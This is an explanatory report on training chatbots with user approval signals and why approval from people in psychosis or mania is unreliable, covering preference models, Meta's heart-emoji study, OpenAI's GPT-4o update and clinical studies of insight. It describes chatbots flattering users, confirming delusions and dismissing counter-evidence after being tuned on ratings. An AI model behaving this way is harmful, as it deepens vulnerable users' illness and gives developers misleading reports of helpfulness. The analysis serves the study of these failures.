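# Training chatbots on user approval when psychosis or mania impairs insight

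## User approval as a training signal, and who is at risk

Companies that run chatbots decide how the next version should behave partly by watching how users react to the current one. Developers can count it as evidence that the chatbot did its job when a user presses a thumbs-up button, comes back the next day, or reports in a survey that life is going better. These are approval signals, meaning measures of whether users like a chatbot. They are less reliable when users have psychosis or mania, two psychiatric states in which people often do not recognise that they are ill, because someone in either state may approve of harmful answers.

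### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a sentence but is poor at conversation. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), one such model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues into gambling legislation and the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn the model into a chatbot in a second phase, called post-training. In the part of post-training that uses human preferences, they start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's judgements of its answers, and then train it to produce answers that people judge favourably.

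That optimisation is a loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model receives a prompt and writes answers, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A reward signal is a number that training pushes the model to increase. Training therefore strengthens any writing habit that tends to raise the number, including habits nobody meant to reward.

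Training produces too many answers for people to score them all. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward signal. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the preference model gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by two points, the chance is about 88%. The preference model's training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for whether a choice was wise. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point as training increases the reward.

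Approval from ordinary users can affect a chatbot's development at three points. Developers can turn ratings directly into a reward, as OpenAI did when it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. They can also train a preference model on ratings. After training, they can use approval to decide whether to release the new version, usually through an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the developer compares their behaviour. OpenAI's pre-launch tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

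*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the last two routes in unusual detail. The team, at Meta, trained a preference model on the heart emojis that users of the company's chatbot could attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand had a heart, so the team assembled a million examples in which a tenth of the answers had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation and a label of heart or no heart. The team then trained versions of Meta's Llama model on a mix of rewards, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the preference model's heart prediction. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and the team used the highest-scoring one to update it.

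In a live A/B test, the version that gave the extra reward a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the version without it, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. When the team optimized too hard for hearts, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The preference model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to protect refusals. These effects occurred with users in general and did not involve illness.

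Han and colleagues also proposed using the preference model, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release new versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live heart reactions.

Retention, the share of users who come back within a given period, is harder to use as a reward because a return visit can't be attributed to any one answer. It fits more naturally into launch decisions. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it did pay attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Retention and ratings also tend to rise together. At Meta, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio was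 associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds.

There is less public information about self-reported wellbeing as a training signal. After problems with the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback, which is closer to wellbeing but not quite the same.

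### Psychosis, mania and insight

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. According to PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, it often brings hallucinations, such as voices nobody else can hear, or delusions, which are beliefs a person holds however strong the evidence against them. It can occur in schizophrenia, in bipolar disorder or after taking certain drugs, and is not a diagnosis in itself. Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and energy, with less need for sleep and often grandiose ideas. Psychosis and mania can occur together.

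In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness of being ill, which includes recognising symptoms as symptoms and accepting that treatment is needed. Clinicians measure the degree of insight with rating scales. The older medical name for its absence, anosognosia, comes from neurology, where it described patients who did not know they were paralysed. To a person without insight, the belief that the neighbours have bugged the flat feels as true as any other belief, so they are not hiding an illness when they say they are well.

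A thumbs-up is useful to a developer only if the user can tell help from harm. Most users roughly can, and when they misjudge an answer they often find out, because the code does not run or the recipe fails. Psychosis or mania can disable the judgement a person needs to notice such mistakes without reducing their satisfaction, which makes their approval an unreliable signal.

Suppose a man in a manic episode has slept three hours in two nights and asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into an invention. He is delighted by an answer that calls the plan visionary and rates it up, but he is annoyed by one that suggests sleep and a call to his doctor, and rates it down. He keeps coming back to the chatbot that agrees with him, and in a survey he would say he has never felt better. His ratings, continued use and survey response all wrongly indicate that the chatbot is helping him by agreeing.

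*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose exchanges with a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The general mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy to the training signal, because people like to hear their beliefs confirmed and rate responses accordingly. A model tuned to those ratings can then behave in ways that don't serve users' long-term wellbeing. They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk, partly because people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

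Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations to test whether users and chatbots reinforce each other. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. Because the "users" were language models, the experiment is better evidence of how chatbots adapt than of how patients do. Agreement also will not please everyone in psychosis, since someone terrified of persecution may take little comfort from hearing that it is real.

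### How many people this concerns

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, according to *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

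OpenAI's estimates count possible signs of psychosis or mania rather than confirmed cases. The company warned that the estimates might change materially, and that its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a million people include 100 who are sick, and a test that is right 99% of the time will flag 99 of them along with nearly 10,000 who are well. OpenAI's system also misses anyone whose illness does not show in what they type.

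The two percentages imply that if the flagged users wrote as many messages as everyone else, only about one in seven of their messages would carry a sign of illness, and fewer if they wrote more. A rating attached to any of their other messages would look like any other user's rating.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand, which left 73 people. Of these, 17 had used chatbots incidentally, such as to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The researchers judged that chatbot use had made psychosis worse in the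 remaining 28, or 0.013% of all the patients.

Of those 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the group with incidental use. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 patients (64%), meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. They classed it as a catalyst, bringing on symptoms in someone previously healthy, in only three. Patients in a first episode could already have had symptoms, because the researchers counted an episode as the first if it was the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychosis, and symptoms can build for some time before that. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

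A Danish study examined the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients, Fortune (2026) reported. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the researchers found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots and 38 with potentially harmful consequences. The most common consequence was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% and OpenAI's figures do not seem comparable, although the paper says they "converge". OpenAI measured the share of one product's users or messages that showed signs of illness in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had done any harm. The Vanderbilt team measured the share of psychiatric patients at one hospital whose clinicians had recorded a harmful use of any chatbot over more than three years. That count misses patients who never mentioned ChatGPT or whose doctors never asked. The Danish 38 come to 0.07% of patients, the same as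 OpenAI's share of users, but this match is no more meaningful.

OpenAI's figure is more relevant to training because it counts people who could rate the chatbot's responses, but it doesn't measure their share of the ratings. Feedback is sparse and comes from a self-selected minority of users. In Meta's data, for example, hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including bonding with the AI. People in psychosis or mania could therefore supply more or less than 0.07% of ratings.

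### The dispute over causation

Newspapers and many clinicians call these cases "AI psychosis", though the phrase is not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it as a provisional description of cases in which delusions appear or intensify alongside sustained chatbot use, sometimes with limited insight and poor judgement. They consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then worsens the condition.

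Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he compares heavy chatbot use to the frequent showers that a patient with bipolar disorder takes during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. He also accepts that a chatbot might worsen an episode or make it start sooner, and thinks it unlikely but possible that one could set off psychosis in a person with no vulnerability. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist whose typology supplied the Vanderbilt team's categories, told the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis in his clinic, but it never came.

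In a few cases, however, the psychosis appears to be new. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, so the chatbot is one of several possible causes. Her case would fit the usual pattern described in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, in which a trigger such as a strong drug or a bereavement acts on an underlying vulnerability.

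At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented record of sycophancy. But chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing over the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the model contributed. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation, and Aarhus University's *New research* says the same of the Danish study.

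Approval signals are a problem whether heavy chatbot use causes illness or is a symptom of it, as long as people who are already ill use chatbots and developers count their reactions. If Sarma's comparison with the showers is right and heavy use is a symptom, a user who relapses will look in the retention figures like one who has come to like the product more.

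## How often insight is impaired, and how it is measured

Some people in psychosis or mania know that they are ill and may judge a chatbot's answers soundly. How badly approval signals fail therefore depends partly on how many people lack that awareness, and published estimates vary widely. *Psychometric evaluation of the Arabic language version of the Birchwood Insight Scale* (Fekih-Romdhane, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of people with schizophrenia who have impaired insight at 30% to 80%, while *Impaired insight in schizophrenia* (Lysaker, Weiden and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 50% to 80%. Much of this variation comes from how and when researchers measure insight.

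### The main scales

In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis described insight as a "correct attitude to a morbid change in oneself". For the next half-century clinicians judged it mostly by impression. *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis* (Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025) reviews the structured scales introduced since the 1980s and identifies 15. Clinicians score nine of them, patients fill in five, and one combines several points of view.

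The quickest measure is item G12, one of 30 items in the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), a standard interview for schizophrenia. A clinician scores lack of judgement and insight from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme), after considering whether the patient understands that they have a disorder, acknowledges its common symptoms and sees a need for treatment. Researchers can take the score from any trial that used the PANSS, even one not designed to study insight. The drawback is that a single score combines these judgements, so a patient who knows that his voices are a symptom but refuses medication could get the same score as one who takes the medication but believes the voices.

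In the Scale to assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD), an interviewer scores each component of insight separately, from 1 (aware) to 5 (unaware). *The relationship between sex and functional outcome in first-episode schizophrenia* lists the components as awareness of having a disorder, of its social consequences, of particular symptoms and of what medication has achieved, plus whether the patient attributes the symptoms to the wrong cause. The full version has 74 items, which is too many for routine care. *The right occipital lobe and poor insight in first-episode psychosis* uses a nine-item version that still has separate items for delusions and hallucinations.

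The British psychiatrist Anthony David developed the Schedule for the Assessment of Insight. He divided insight into awareness of illness, relabelling of unusual experiences as abnormal, and acceptance of treatment. A researcher scores the schedule against written criteria. An expanded version adds items such as awareness of emotional changes, but according to *Insight, distress and coping styles in schizophrenia* it is unclear how these fit David's three parts, so studies have used the total score.

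Patients complete the Birchwood Insight Scale themselves. It is based on David's model and has eight statements, including "I am mentally well", "I do not need medication" and a statement that the doctor is right to prescribe medication. In the original format, patients mark each statement agree, disagree or unsure. An answer that indicates insight scores two points, "unsure" scores one, and the opposite answer scores zero.

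The Insight Scale for Affective Disorders (ISAD) is a version of the SUMD adapted for mood disorders, including bipolar disorder. Three of its 17 items cover awareness of the disorder, of the effects of medication and of the social consequences, and the other 14 cover individual symptoms such as reduced sleep or fast speech. A clinician scores each item from 1 (full awareness) to 5 (no awareness), or scores a symptom 0 if the patient does not have it.

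The 15 statements in the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale concern how a person treats their own beliefs in general and do not mention having an illness. *Cognitive insight in psychosis* describes the scale's two parts. Nine statements, scored from 0 to 27 in total, measure self-reflectiveness, such as willingness to consider that one's beliefs are wrong. The other six, scored from 0 to 18 in total, measure self-certainty, such as "I know better than anyone else what my problems are". Good cognitive insight means high self-reflectiveness and low self-certainty.

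### How far the scales agree

Clinicians using the same scale mostly agree. Hazan and colleagues report reliability coefficients of 0.79 to 0.90 for the parts of the SUMD, where 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians agree more about patients' awareness of hallucinations than about their awareness of negative symptoms, such as blunted emotion and withdrawal.

Agreement between scales is weaker. The short SUMD and Item G12 have a correlation of 0.67, so they share about 45% of their variance. Birchwood scores correlate with observers' ratings at about 0.5 in schizophrenia and bipolar I disorder, the form of bipolar disorder with full manic episodes. In a study that Hazan and colleagues describe, the correlation between the Birchwood scale and the SUMD was 0.39 when patients took the tests in one order and 0.80 when they took them in the other. Perhaps a long interview about their illness changes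 how patients then fill in a form, or filling in the form changes how they answer in the interview.

A meta-analysis cited in the same review found that cognitive insight correlates only weakly (0.16) with the awareness of illness that the other scales measure.

It is awkward to ask people to report on their own lack of insight. The Birchwood scale partly avoids this problem by asking patients whether they are ill rather than how much insight they have. The researcher, who already knows the diagnosis, marks the answers right or wrong, so a man with untreated delusions who sincerely writes that he is mentally well correctly gets a low score. The scale works only when someone else has established the diagnosis, because a healthy person who truthfully gave the same answers would get the same low score.

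The Beck scale has no outside answer to check responses against. For *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, Engh, Friis and colleagues (2007) gave it to 143 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 92 with bipolar disorder and 64 healthy volunteers in Oslo. Average self-certainty was 8.2, 7.4 and 8.0 respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. The patients' self-reflectiveness was slightly but not significantly higher than the volunteers'. Part of the reason the groups scored similarly was that four of the statements seemed to refer to psychotic experiences, and healthy people, who had not had them, often left those statements blank. People may also have no way of knowing that they are unusually sure of themselves. The scale cannot distinguish patients from healthy people, but within the schizophrenia group self-certainty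 did rise with poor insight on Item G12, with a correlation of 0.38.

Self-report can also be wrong because patients know what staff would like to hear. Someone who wants to leave hospital has good reason to agree that the doctor was right. Hazan and colleagues found that self-report scales typically gave lower insight scores than clinicians did, although one might expect this motive to raise them. They list several possible causes, including social desirability and real deficits in self-awareness, and recommend combining clinicians' ratings, self-report and the views of people who know the patient.

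### Why published rates for schizophrenia differ so much

Each of these scales produces a range of scores, so the percentage of people with impaired insight depends on which scores researchers count as impaired. Lysaker and colleagues examined the Item G12 scores of 1,431 people with schizophrenia at the start of CATIE, a US trial that compared antipsychotic drugs between 2001 and 2004. Insight was unimpaired in 22%, and the impairment was minimal in 18%, mild in 27%, moderate in 24%, moderate-severe in 6%, and severe or extreme in 4%. The rate of impaired insight in this group is therefore about 78% if any impairment counts, about 60% if it must be at least mild, about 34% if at least moderate, and about 10% if at least moderate-severe.

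| Lowest score counted as impaired | Participants impaired | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (minimal) | 1,122 | 78% |
| 3 (mild) | 864 | 60% |
| 4 (moderate) | 477 | 33% |
| 5 (moderate-severe) | 138 | 10% |

In the same group of patients, moving the cut-off for impaired insight from 2 to 4 can produce rates that span nearly the whole published range. Researchers use different cut-offs. Engh and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as poor insight and found it in 50% of their schizophrenia group. Vlachos, Selakovic and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse*, used 4 or more. Lysaker and colleagues chose 5 because patients' and doctors' ratings of how ill the patients were clearly differed from that score upwards. *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia* reports impaired insight in 46 of 67 patients (69%), using a cut-off of 3. With a cut-off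 of 4, it would have been 21 (31%).

Studies that use the SUMD also define poor insight differently. *A proxy measure of clinical insight in psychosis* added up three general items and counted a total of 7 or more as poor insight. *Insight in Individuals With First-episode Psychosis* (Mamano-Grande, Punsoda-Puche and colleagues, 2025) scored three similar items separately, counting 1 or 2 as good insight, 3 as partial, and 4 or 5 as poor. A patient who scores 2, 2 and 3 has poor insight by the first rule, but good insight on two items and partial insight on the third by the second rule.

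The phase of illness matters at least as much. Vlachos and colleagues followed people in a first episode of psychosis who had come to the emergency units of five Athens hospitals. At the start, 84% lacked insight, compared with 31% a month later and 13% after a year. The last figure is probably too low, because only 88 of the 225 people recruited completed all three assessments, and the researchers suspect that lack of insight was one reason patients dropped out.

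Mamano-Grande and colleagues saw a similar fall among 90 young patients in the Barcelona area, most of them living with their parents. In hospital, 62% had poor awareness of having a disorder, and about two months after discharge 28% did. Among those assessed both times, 57% improved and 22% had poor awareness throughout. The rate also depended on which kind of awareness was measured. In hospital, only 28% had poor awareness of what their medication was doing. A paper could report either this figure or the 62% as the rate of poor insight during a first episode.

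Many patients' insight does not improve with treatment. In *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026), 443 patients began four weeks of treatment with the antipsychotic amisulpride. By the end, insight had improved in 54% of those reassessed, stayed the same in 34% and worsened in 12%. Some patients counted as unchanged had little or no room to improve because they started with full or nearly full insight. Psychotic symptoms responded more strongly. The share of patients in remission rose from 10% to 67% over the same four weeks, so some people's delusions and voices faded before their awareness of illness changed. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 40 studies described in *Insight into schizophrenia* found only a weak link between insight and the severity of symptoms. For symptoms such as delusions, the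 link was stronger in the acute phase.

Setting is harder to separate from phase, because hospitals treat people when they are most ill. Still, although both groups were early in their illness, patients in the amisulpride trial started with an average Item G12 score of about 3.6, while the median in Athens was 5. The Athens patients had arrived at emergency units, whereas the trial enrolled people willing to take part in a drug study. A World Health Organization survey published in 1973 found that almost nine in ten patients with schizophrenia lacked insight. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues trace the long-standing assumption that poor insight is a core feature of the illness to that survey.

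The figures for acute illness matter most to a developer worried about ratings, because a chatbot's agreement is most likely to feed an active delusion then. They range from 62% to 84% in the Barcelona and Athens studies. The CATIE participants had a mean age of about 41 and had volunteered for a long trial, so they are a better guide to people with an established illness. Researchers chose all the cut-offs for clinical purposes, so none marks the point at which someone stops recognising a harmful answer.

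### Mania

Fewer researchers have studied insight in mania. The bipolar figure that looks most comparable to the schizophrenia rates comes from Engh and colleagues, who used the same cut-off on Item G12 and found poor insight in 14% of their bipolar group, against 50% of their schizophrenia group. The 14% is misleading as a rate for mania because most of the bipolar patients were not manic. Very few were in hospital, and only four of the 92 had delusions or hallucinations above the usual threshold. Almost half had bipolar II disorder, in which people do not have full manic episodes.

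In *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, Chang and Huang (2025) studied mania in 52 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. Patients with more severe mania tended to have worse insight, with a correlation of 0.81 between scores on the ISAD and a standard mania scale.

The scoring inflates that correlation. Because a symptom the patient lacks scores 0 and a symptom he is fully aware of scores 1, the total rises with the number of symptoms even when awareness is perfect. A patient with ten symptoms who recognises all of them scores 10 on the symptom items, and so does a patient with two symptoms who recognises neither. The mania scale also includes an insight item, so the two scales overlap. The three general items avoid the counting problem because they apply to every patient. After Chang and Huang adjusted for cognitive test scores, the correlation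 with mania was 0.37 for those three items and 0.81 for the symptom items. Insight probably worsens with the severity of mania, but less steeply than the original correlation suggests.

The patients' own views of their illness matched the clinicians' only loosely. Their answers to a questionnaire about attitudes to illness and treatment correlated with the clinicians' ISAD ratings at a strength of 0.36. Self-report was even less reliable in *Mood self-assessment in bipolar disorder*, by da Silva, Mograbi and colleagues, in which patients rated their mood on 16 items. Manic patients mostly reported nothing unusual, giving answers similar to those of patients in normal mood on 14 of the items. Depressed patients could report that their mood had changed, and gave similar answers to patients in normal mood on only two.

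Chang and Huang also assessed their patients after the worst of the episode had passed. They waited until treatment had made the patients fairly stable, so that they could cooperate. This took 22 days on average, and by then the typical mania score was in the mild range. Nearly all studies of insight underrepresent the people with the least insight to some degree, because those people are the least likely to agree to an interview about their illness. Neither Engh and colleagues nor Chang and Huang give the share of people who lack insight at the height of a manic episode. It is presumably well above 14%, because insight fell with severity in Taiwan.

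Insight tends to return as mania subsides. *The association between insight and symptoms*, an Italian study that followed bipolar inpatients, found that mania and insight improved together. The review *Insight in bipolar disorder* concludes that insight is worse during an episode than in remission. It also reports worse insight in mixed episodes, which combine manic and depressive symptoms, than in pure mania, though researchers disagree on this. Some people may not fully regain insight, since 14% of Engh and colleagues' mostly stable bipolar patients still had poor insight. Almost nothing is known about whether manic people become surer of their beliefs in general. *Cognitive insight and introspective accuracy in individuals with bipolar disorder* searched for studies of such questions across all phases of the disorder and found five.

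### Does insight mean agreeing with the doctor?

Critics of the concept of insight can point to the scales used to measure it. A patient gains points on the Birchwood scale for agreeing that the doctor was right to prescribe medication and that a stay in hospital was necessary. A woman who knows she has schizophrenia would lose points if she refused a drug because it made her gain 20 kilos, or thought that a particular admission did her more harm than good. Clinician-rated scales have a related weakness, because the person judging whether the patient is right often belongs to the profession the patient disagrees with. Hazan and colleagues accept that such scales are open to rater bias and may leave out the patient's own experience. Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues add that interviewers tend to give worse insight ratings to people who express themselves poorly.

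Insight scores can also depend on culture. Someone who hears a dead relative's voice and attributes it to a spirit may be giving the explanation most of her neighbours would, but she will score lower on a scale that accepts only illness as the correct cause. Researchers developed most of the scales in North America and Europe. According to Hazan and colleagues, none of the 15 has been formally tested to see whether its scores mean the same thing in different cultures.

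Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues gave an Arabic version of the Birchwood scale to 148 long-stay patients in Lebanon. Two of the eight statements, including "I am mentally well", were only weakly related to the rest, so the researchers dropped them. Translation or culture may explain this, but a simpler possibility is that some patients who called themselves well were right, since the study admitted only patients in partial or full recovery.

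Defenders reply that insight scores predict patients' outcomes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In Athens, 22 of the 88 patients relapsed within the year, and poor insight at one month was associated with relapse even after Vlachos and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, age and other factors. But they defined relapse as a return to hospital, and people who disagree with their doctors may be more likely to stop treatment and be readmitted, so disagreement alone could also predict relapse. In the amisulpride trial, each point of improvement on Item G12 was associated with roughly double the odds of remission, but insight and remission were both rated from the same PANSS interview. Change in insight explained only 1% of the differences between patients on a broader measure of functioning.

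A better reply is that insight can improve quickly. The share of Athens patients without insight fell from 84% to 31% within a month of starting an antipsychotic, and a considered objection to psychiatry or a belief shared with one's community would not usually disappear that fast. Some patients may have learned what to say, but it is hard to believe that most did. The Barcelona results also suggest that the scores measure more than deference to doctors. If patients were only accepting or rejecting the doctor's whole account, poor awareness of the disorder would be about as common as poor awareness of the medication's effects, but it was more than twice as common.

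The criticism therefore applies more to some parts of insight than to others. Acceptance of treatment is the part most mixed up with obedience, but it has little bearing on whether a thumbs-up is reliable, since a user can distrust psychiatrists and still notice that a chatbot is talking nonsense. Recognising a delusion or a voice as a symptom matters much more for reliability. A single G12 score combines these parts, so there is reason for caution when a rate is based on that item alone, and more reason when someone proposes to overrule a person because of it.

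### People without a diagnosis

All these percentages describe people who had already been diagnosed by a clinician and, in most cases, had agreed to be studied. Many of the chatbot users at risk have done neither. In the amisulpride trial, half the patients had been psychotic for four months or more before treatment, and the trial excluded anyone whose illness had begun more than two years earlier. In the Barcelona study, the average delay was 97 days and the longest was almost two years. In that time, a person could rate many chatbot answers without appearing in any psychiatric record. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use were at this early stage.

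The closest available figures are for first-episode patients on arrival, 84% in Athens and 62% in Barcelona, but these could be too high or too low for people not yet in treatment. People reach an emergency unit when their illness has become severe, and someone in the early weeks of a psychosis may still half-doubt their new beliefs. But poor insight may also delay treatment, and if it does, people who have not yet come in have less insight than those who have. For the same reason, multiplying OpenAI's count of users with possible signs of illness by any of these rates would give a number with no clear meaning.

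Giving chatbot users one of the questionnaires would not help much either. On the Birchwood scale, a healthy user would truthfully mark that he is mentally well and does not need a doctor. A user in the first weeks of a psychosis might give the same answers, so the scale would not distinguish the two.

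## Thumbs-up ratings given by people who cannot see the harm

Suppose a woman in the first weeks of a psychosis believes that her neighbours and her employer are working together to watch her. She tells a chatbot her evidence, including a van that has parked on her street twice and a colleague's odd remark, and asks whether she is crazy. The chatbot replies that she is not, that the pattern is real and that most people would have missed it. She is relieved to be believed at last and presses thumbs-up.

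*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports on real conversations in which users' delusions grew. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence.

### From a click to a changed model

The woman's click sends the company her conversation as well as her rating. A rating allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the developer of Claude stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. Anthropic unlinks the feedback from the user's account before using it and does not combine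 it with the user's other conversations.

The developer then pools her rating with everyone else's. In a system like Meta's, which trained a preference model on heart emojis, her entry would contain her suspicions, the chatbot's confirmation and a label of 1 for approval. It would not record that the suspicions are symptoms. From many such entries, the preference model learns to reward confirmation in conversations like hers, and the chatbot becomes more likely to confirm another user's fears about a van on the street.

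The woman also saw only one answer instead of choosing between two, so her rating doesn't show whether she would have preferred a reply that took her fear seriously and suggested other explanations. Nor does it show whether she approved of the last answer or of something earlier in the conversation.

A preference model can learn what raters like almost as well from single ratings as from comparisons, whether or not their liking is a good guide. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired choices, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a preference model on what was left. It was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than a model trained on the full pairs.

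Preference models can also tolerate careless ratings, because mistakes made by pressing the wrong button at random favour no particular kind of answer and matter less as ratings accumulate. But mistakes caused by poor insight mostly favour the same kind of answer. Suppose that in conversations about persecution, 80% of ratings for answers that confirm the belief are thumbs-up, compared with 40% for answers that question it. A preference model that fits these ratings perfectly will score confirmation higher, and ten times as many ratings will only make the estimate more precise. Training therefore treats an answer that harms the woman as a good one.

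A preference model trained on user reactions is unlikely to detect the factual error. Meta's was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone or style. When they trained the chatbot on the model's predictions, the most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are likely to bring up private fears or grand ideas.

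A mistaken thumbs-up would do less damage if the user later took it back. Someone who sends an unwise message on a chatbot's advice may regret it within the hour and return to the conversation to complain. A user with a delusion would first have to recognise that the belief was false. The Athens study of first-episode psychosis found that many patients regain insight with treatment, but this can take weeks or months, and some never regain it.

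Even if she recovers, the developer may not learn of her regret. She may tell her sister or her psychiatrist but never the chatbot. If she opens a new conversation to say that the chatbot misled her, nothing connects the complaint to her earlier thumbs-up, because Anthropic separates feedback from accounts and other conversations. This protects her privacy, but it also means that her complaint doesn't correct the original rating.

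### Who presses the button

Most people never rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. With so few ratings, the feedback depends heavily on the habits of the people who give them.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. It cites a chatbot deployment in which only 34% of feedback was positive, although the estimated true quality was 83%. Claude's users show the opposite tendency, and about 80% of their ratings are positive. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the product, so a correction that works for one chatbot could make another's figures less accurate.

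The standard statistical remedy is post-stratification, which divides interactions into groups, estimates quality within each group and then weights the groups by their true size. This can correct for a group that rates too often or too seldom, but not for one that approves of harmful answers, because the estimate within that group will still be too high. If people in psychosis gave fewer ratings than their numbers warranted, reweighting would give their mistaken approval more influence.

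None of these studies recorded whether the raters were ill, and illness could raise or lower the number of ratings people give. A woman who thinks she is under surveillance may avoid a button that sends her conversation to a company. A man in a manic episode who believes he has made a great discovery may want the company to see it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. It isn't known how many of them were ill, but people willing to email a chief executive would presumably also press a thumbs-up button.

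### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of user approval going wrong in a released chatbot followed a month later. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with an updated version, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. Each change, including the reward signal based on thumbs ratings, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

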